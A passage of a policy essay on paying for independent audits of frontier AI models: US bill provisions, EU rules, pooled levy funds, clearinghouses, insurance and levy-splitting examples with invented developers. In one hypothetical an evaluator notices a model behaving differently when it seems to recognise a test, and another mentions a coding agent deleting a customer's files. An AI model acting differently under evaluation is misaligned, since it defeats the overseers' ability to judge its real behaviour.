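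The ban on financial interests would probably stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, which has invested in it, but not from auditing OpenAI. The ban may not stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic, its business partner, because a court could decide that a "financial interest" means shares or loans, not an ordinary commercial partnership. The term can't cover every payment, because the bill expressly allows developers to pay their auditors.

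The ban on result-based pay would prevent the crudest abuses, such as a $1 million bonus for a clean report. But a developer could still replace an auditor whose report it disliked, so auditors would face the same pressure as those hired by factories in Gujarat.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest companies

The bill adds a second check for "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and other safeguards were good enough, whereas the yearly auditor checks only whether the developer has followed its framework.

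Several requirements would make the IVO harder to influence than an ordinary auditor. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to a finished report before the government saw it. To get a licence, it would also have to disclose its funding sources and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The department would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost that independence.

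An IVO probably couldn't be fully independent of an industry that supplies all its customers. For example, if four companies are large enough to need an IVO and one IVO works for two of them at $10 million each, losing either client would cost it half its verification income. The Commerce Department would have to decide in its regulations whether that is acceptable. A strict limit on income from one client could rule out specialist evaluators and leave the work to big consulting firms, which have more clients but may also sell other services to the AI companies.

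The verification section has no rule of its own on payment. The ban on result-based pay is in the separate clause on yearly audits, so the department might have to extend it to IVOs through its conflict-of-interest regulations. The verification section also doesn't set a minimum contract term for IVOs or require developers to explain why they changed IVOs.

The threat of lawsuits would give IVOs little reason to be strict. A licensed IVO couldn't be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", and the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is sensible, because few organisations would accept the work if one honest mistake could bankrupt them, but the bill also protects IVOs that are careless.

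An IVO's main incentive to report problems would instead have to be the threat of losing its licence. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. Suppose an IVO earns $20 million a year and would lose five years' income, or $100 million, if it lost its licence. If there is a 5% chance that anyone will discover a problem it has overlooked, its expected loss is $5 million, which is less than one year's fee from the client it might upset by reporting the problem.

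Better checking would raise that 5%. The bill would let the department order extra assessments to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. These checks would be most useful if the department ordered them at random and assigned them to a different IVO, but the bill requires neither. GAO would also report to Congress every year on how independent the IVOs were, which could expose a weak market even if it missed individual weak assessments.

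### Other proposals in Congress

An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required audits of frontier developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Its sponsors released the text on 4 June 2026, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

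The draft proposed $100 million a year for federal AI oversight, plus licensing fees. This mix would protect the government's work if the number of licences fell. If auditors paid for the licences, they would probably pass the cost on to the developers who hired them.

A freeze on state laws could have stopped New York's levy before the first invoices went out. President Trump's December 2025 executive order also threatens the levy. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court if they think the laws conflict with a light national standard, and DWT considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets. If New York lost such a case, DIGIT could lose its income along with its powers.

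Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published a version in October. That version wouldn't require evaluators to have a licence, so their independence would depend heavily on who chose them and what other rules applied. The voluntary White House accord doesn't settle how independent evaluators would be either.

### What the EU can charge for

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for finished AI systems and for the general-purpose models that many of them use. Some high-risk systems, such as certain facial recognition software, need a certificate from a notified body, the same type of private certifier that approves breast implants. The company that makes the system normally chooses and pays the certifier. The Act requires lower fees for small companies, but they still pay the certifier directly.

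General-purpose models don't need such a certificate, but developers of the most capable ones must test them for serious risks at their own expense. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, whom the developer can't choose. It can demand the access needed for the evaluation.

The Act doesn't let the Commission charge developers for these evaluations, so the money has to come from the EU's budget. The Digital Services Act fee can't pay for them, because it covers the supervision of large online services under that law. OpenAI, if profitable, could therefore owe a fee for the supervision of ChatGPT as an online service, while taxpayers would pay for the Commission to test the model behind it.

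In its proposal for what became the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the Commission asked for a narrower power to charge fees. It wanted to assess some high-risk systems itself before they went on sale, if the same company had made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The company would pay the Commission for the assessment. If the Commission gave the work to a notified body of its choice, the company would pay that body directly.

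## How could an AI testing levy work without giving payers control?

New York will charge large AI developers for oversight without testing their models, and Illinois will require outside audits but let developers pick the auditor. A pooled fund could combine New York's charge with Illinois's outside audits. Developers would have to pay into the fund, but someone else would choose and pay the people who examine their models. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues described in some detail how such a fund could work.

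### Following the money

A legislature would first have to require developers to pay the levy in advance. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and check the quality of their work. A separate fund administrator would collect the fees, assign evaluators and pay them.

The administrator would be part of the oversight body but have its own governors, and neither developers nor evaluators could help run it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the US audit regulator, the PCAOB. An independent auditor would check the accounts each year and publish the results.

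The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues don't suggest amounts, so the table uses invented ones for a fund of $100 million a year.

| Account | What it pays for | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations and monitoring | $65 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests and investigations after incidents | $15 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and grants | $8 million |
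| Public reporting | Combined findings for the public | $2 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals and audits | $10 million |

The reserve matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose an evaluator finds no serious problem with a model in March, and in June criminals use the model to shut down a port. Someone then has to investigate whether the evaluator missed a warning sign, but the developer and the evaluator may both prefer not to find out. Under this plan, documented risks or new evidence would release money for the investigation, and neither party could veto it.

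Grants for new evaluators also help with independence, because the fund can't choose freely if there are only two organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on it.

Suppose the fund wants to know whether a new model from Lark, an invented developer, could help attackers break into electricity networks. Three evaluators submit plans costing $3 million, $2 million and $1 million. The evaluator with the cheapest plan has nowhere secure to keep an unreleased model, so the fund's allocation committee rules it out before comparing prices. The committee then chooses the $2 million plan over the $3 million one. Committee members serve fixed terms, disclose any conflicts of interest and step aside when they have one. Lark can comment on the technical requirements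 before the bidding, but it has no vote.

Lark can object to the choice if it can document a conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications. It would have good grounds if the lead evaluator's husband owned shares in a rival, but none if its only complaint was that the evaluator had written a harsh report on its last model. Lark might still raise a series of weak objections to delay the work, so the fund would need a short deadline for objections.

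The fund would pay the $2 million in stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data, hands over evidence that others can inspect, and submits the final report. The evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow the agreed plan, but its pay wouldn't depend on how many problems it found. The officials who make the payments wouldn't see the findings.

Paying people to follow a plan can discourage curiosity. In the second week, the evaluator might notice that the model behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test, and investigating this properly would take another month. Kalkar and colleagues would allow her to change the plan if she documented and justified the change, but she would lose money unless the fund paid for the extra month.

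### A committee or a lottery?

The best evidence for pooled funding comes from the Gujarat experiment, in which pollution auditors became much more honest after researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. The proposed AI fund would also pay from a pool and could use its reserve to repeat tests, but a committee would choose the evaluators instead of assigning them at random.

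A committee can match a biologist to a question about viruses, but it can also have favourites, and developers can try to influence it. Evaluators would also have a new incentive to please the oversight body, because the committee would consider that body's reviews of their past work. This incentive would be good if the reviewers repeated tests and rewarded accuracy, but worse if they mainly checked paperwork or if the government of the day wanted reassuring reports.

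Anthropic, which would probably have to pay such a levy, has suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially in high-stakes cases. The committee could similarly shortlist three or four suitable evaluators and draw lots. That would keep most of the benefit of expert selection while staying closer to what worked in Gujarat, although the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the lottery.

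### A voluntary clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private AI auditors, assign them to audits, and help new audit firms get started. The biggest difference from the pooled fund is that developers would pay the fee only if they opted in.

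An opt-in fee may be easier to get through Congress than a compulsory one, but a developer that expected a bad audit could stay out, and a member could threaten to leave after a harsh report. The clearinghouse would then have a financial reason to keep its members happy, even though no member could pick its own auditor. Koivula and Tlaie's fund, which would begin with contributions from leading AI companies, has the same weakness. So does the International Accord, through which clothing brands jointly pay for factory safety programmes, because brands choose whether to sign.

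A voluntary scheme could work better if developers lost business by staying out. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. A developer that wanted those contracts would have a strong reason to join the clearinghouse and stay in it. The requirements would do less to attract developers that don't sell to governments.

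Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. The White House would have less direct influence over private auditors than over government testers. But a president who could pressure a testing agency could also pressure a federal clearinghouse that chose the auditors. Assigning auditors by lottery under published rules would make that harder.

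### Could insurers or customers pay?

Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers or business customers pay for audits. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers because both have better reasons than developers to want accurate audits.

Insurers have a long history of paying for inspections. According to Koivula and Tlaie, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV system of inspection companies. The arrangement suited boilers because an explosion usually damaged the owner's own building, and the association had to pay when its inspectors missed a fault.

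An AI insurer might pay for only a small part of the damage from a disaster. Suppose a model could cause a $50 billion disaster, the developer's policy covers $1 billion, and a $2 million test would cut the chance of the disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The test would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, but it would save the insurer only $1 million on average. That is less than the test costs, so the insurer wouldn't order it.

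A government could require developers to buy more insurance, but insurers may not want to sell it. One faulty model could harm thousands of an insurer's customers on the same day, whereas car accidents mostly happen separately. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests quickly, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the government to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

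Insurance is better suited to small, frequent accidents, such as a coding agent deleting a customer's files. An insurer would soon notice from its claims if an auditor kept approving agents that did this.

Business customers also have little reason to pay for some tests. A hospital that buys a model to read scans has a good reason to pay for an honest test of whether the model misses tumours, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether it could help a stranger make a virus. If 50 hospitals use the model, each may also wait for another to pay.

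### What existing schemes can teach

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* shows that the regulator ordered 31 reviews that year. The 19 reviews that finished during the year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each.

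Charging only the firm that causes concern means careful firms don't subsidise careless ones, as they do under most levies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar power to order extra assessments of AI systems. The law would need to define when a regulator could use it, since a $3 million review could be a serious punishment for a small developer even if the reviewers found nothing wrong.

The British scheme's weakness is that the firm usually appoints its own reviewer. Firms appointed the reviewer in 26 of the 31 cases, and the FCA did in the other five. The FCA must approve the firm's choice, and the firm can't steer the review towards its best-run departments. But the reviewer may still hope to win other work from the firm. An AI regulator could avoid this by appointing every reviewer itself.

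Appointing an expert also takes time. Contracts Finder (2026), the British government's procurement site, lists a £265,807.50 contract for a skilled person. The buyer used an existing agreement with suppliers, but the three-month contract still started six weeks after the closing date. Kalkar and colleagues cite figures showing leading AI companies release models about two months apart on average. At that pace, holding a new competition for every model could leave evaluators testing models that developers had already replaced. The fund could instead assign an evaluator to a developer for a year or two, then rotate evaluators, as Koivula and Tlaie recommend.

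The Health Effects Institute, an American organisation that studies air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor industry. Its research and review committees assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. Industry groups had disputed two studies that linked fine-particle pollution to premature death, but a reanalysis the institute published in 2000 largely confirmed them. This shows that a body partly funded by industry can publish a result its funders won't like, though one example can't prove that the institute is always impartial.

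The institute is vulnerable because a carmaker or a hostile government could stop contributing. It studies a pollutant's general effects and doesn't decide whether a company may sell a new engine, so any one carmaker has less to gain from influencing it. This makes it a better model for funding shared research on AI testing than for funding a verdict on Lark's next model.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, shows how to protect the independence of people paid by a single company. Meta initially provided $130 million over six years through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The trust employs the board's members under its own contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a contract early, so Meta can't dismiss a member on its own.

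But Meta decides whether to add more money, as it did in May 2026, so the protection weakens as the trust's balance falls. An AI evaluator with six years of funding could be blunt in the first year but might be more careful in the fifth, when its staff were worried about keeping their jobs. A developer could reduce this problem by topping up the trust every year so that it always held three years of funding. A compulsory levy would go further, because the developer couldn't decide to stop paying.

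### Dividing $100 million among three developers

Whoever runs a pooled fund still has to decide how much each developer owes. Suppose three companies pay into it. Harbor is a technology giant that earns most of its money from advertising. Lark sells AI services and loses money because it spends so much on new models. Pine is a small, profitable company that improves existing models cheaply.

| | Harbor | Lark | Pine |
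|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150 billion | $45 billion | $5 billion |
| AI development spending | $38 billion | $60 billion | $2 billion |
| Profit or loss | $49 billion profit | $25 billion loss | $1 billion profit |
| **Equal shares** | $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $33.3 million |
| **Shares by revenue** | $75 million | $22.5 million | $2.5 million |
| **Shares by AI spending** | $38 million | $60 million | $2 million |
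| **Shares by profit** | $98 million | $0 | $2 million |

Splitting the bill equally would cost Harbor the least. It would owe 0.07% of its profit, while Pine would owe 3.3%. Lark would pay nothing if the fund charged by profit, even though it spends more on AI than the other two combined. Charging by revenue would make Harbor pay three-quarters of the bill, largely because it sells a lot of advertising.

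AI development spending is probably the best of these bases for an AI levy. Like New York's levy, a levy on this spending would reach developers that have no sales yet. The main difficulty is deciding what counts. Harbor might buy $10 billion of chips and describe them as equipment for its cloud customers, then use them at night to train models. The fund would need the right to check developers' accounts.

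The levy also has to raise the right amount. If all the AI spending in the table counted, the 0.05% rate that Koivula and Tlaie suggest would raise only $50 million, so the fund would have to double the rate to cover its costs.

A minimum payment makes small developers pay more. If every developer had to pay at least $5 million and the fund divided the rest in proportion to AI spending, Pine's bill would rise from $2 million to $5 million. Lark would save $1.8 million and Harbor $1.2 million, amounts too small to matter to either. A minimum makes more sense if the fund charges by profit, because Lark would otherwise pay nothing.

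A cap limits how much the fund depends on one company, but it has to be fairly high when there are few payers. Suppose the fund charges companies in proportion to their AI spending, and no company may supply more than half its income. Lark's bill would fall from $60 million to $50 million, while Harbor's would rise to $47.5 million and Pine's to $2.5 million. With a cap of 40%, Lark and Harbor would each pay $40 million, and Pine would have to pay the remaining $20 million, ten times its original bill. To keep Pine's bill at $2 million under the lower cap, the government would have to contribute $18 million from taxes.

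Exempting small firms costs the others very little. If the fund excused any company that spent less than $3 billion on AI, Pine would pay nothing, and Lark and Harbor would cover its $2 million by paying about $1.2 million and $800,000 more, respectively. But once Pine's spending passed $3 billion, it would suddenly owe about $3 million. The fund could avoid this jump by ignoring the first $1 billion of every company's spending. Pine would then owe about $1 million, and its bill would rise gradually as its spending grew.

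Developers exempt from the fee could still have their models tested. If one of Pine's cheap models turned out to be dangerous, the fund could test it and the larger developers would cover the cost.

Kalkar and colleagues would also account for how much work each developer creates, using bands based on factors such as the number of model families, major changes and the complexity of the assessment. Suppose the $65 million of core verification consists of $30 million for Lark's models, $25 million for Harbor's and $10 million for Pine's. If each company paid for its own evaluations and the fund divided the other $35 million by AI spending, Lark would owe $51 million, Harbor $38.3 million and Pine $10.7 million. This is fairer to companies with few models to test, but Pine would pay more than five times as much as it would if the fund divided the full $100 million by AI spending. A discount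 for small firms would be worth adding to this version.

### Lobbying over the budget

Developers that can't choose their evaluator can still ask politicians to shrink the fund. House Republicans tried to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2025, even though it doesn't need taxpayers' money. CFO Dive quoted the view that scrapping a visible fee appealed to the White House.

A law could set the fund's budget for several years at a time and raise it automatically with testing costs. Politicians could still change the law, but they would have to do so openly, and couldn't cut off the fund's money just by failing to pass a yearly budget. A reserve would help with interruptions of a few weeks, as the FDA's did during the 2025 shutdown, but would offer little protection against a government that wants to close the fund permanently.

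Developers may also care more about how the fee is spent than about its size. They could ask the fund to move $10 million from evaluations to research on better testing methods. This might be sensible, but it would mean fewer people examining the developers' models that year. The fund should have to publicly explain any large transfer between its accounts.

### Control of the model

An evaluator paid by a levy may still soften her findings for fear of losing access to a developer's future models, as Brundage and colleagues point out. To remove that fear, the law would also have to stop developers from refusing access.

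Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share the information an evaluation needs, and have an arbitrator make binding decisions when developers and evaluators disagree. They would also allow evaluators to report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. For example, if Lark refused to provide a version of its model without the usual safeguards, the evaluator could report that she couldn't tell whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and Lark couldn't present that as a pass.

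Some developers might accept an inconclusive report if it let them release a model on time. Under Anthropic's framework, if an evaluator hadn't had enough time or access, a government agency could seek to ban the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. This would give developers a much stronger reason to grant access.

No experiment has tested these rules on AI developers. The closest support comes from banks and nuclear plants, which examiners and inspectors have had a legal right to enter for decades. This shows that a right of entry is practical, but not how much it improves the judgement of examiners and inspectors.

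### A payer too large to lose

If the fund charges by AI spending, Lark supplies 60% of its income. Washington Mutual supplied at most 15% of the income of the bank regulator that failed to control it. But the bank could have moved to another regulator, whereas Lark couldn't stop paying the levy just because it disliked a report. The evidence from banking and from car testing in Chile suggests that removing this kind of choice does a lot to keep inspectors strict. However, neither case involved a regulator that got most of its money from one company that couldn't leave.

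Lark could still go bankrupt, or spend years fighting its bill in court. Collecting fees in advance would protect the fund for the rest of the year. After that, Harbor would owe $95 million and Pine $5 million if the budget stayed the same, and both would probably demand cuts. Some cuts would be reasonable, since the fund would no longer have Lark's models to test. A reserve would give the fund time to make those cuts without dismissing evaluators partway through their work.

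Evaluators also need protection against payments from outside the fund. For example, Lark might offer an evaluator a $5 million contract to fix the weaknesses she had just found. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. They base this rule on the American law that limits what else auditors can sell to their clients. They would also remove anyone from an evaluation if that person or a close relative held shares in the company.

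### Hopes of a job

An evaluator may go easy on a developer because she wants to work there later. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year and could earn $1 million at Lark. The move would be worth an extra $3.5 million over five years. If a cooling-off rule made her wait a year, it would still be worth $2.8 million, so most of the temptation would remain. A five-year wait would remove more of it, but might discourage good people from becoming evaluators.

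Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions, since an evaluator who has just left a developer may also find it hard to criticise former colleagues. Such rules don't cover every connection. In January 2026 the SEC chose Demetrios Logothetis to lead the PCAOB, according to a report carried alongside CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Chair ‘Deeply Troubled’ By GOP’s Plans to Shutter U.S. Audit Regulator*. Logothetis had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects, but he had retired in 2019, so a two-year rule would not have excluded him. But few people without that kind of career would know as much about how a large audit firm works.

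The evidence on later jobs is mixed. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing as showing that incentives like these bias findings in favour of management, but the study of American state bank examiners found no sign that hopes of working at a bank made them lenient. Neither auditors nor examiners faced a pay gap as large as the one in AI.

The levy could narrow that gap by paying evaluators more. Paying 50 senior evaluators an extra $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which is a large part of a $100 million fund. But moving to Lark would then be worth $400,000 a year to the evaluator instead of $700,000, and good evaluators would be easier to recruit.
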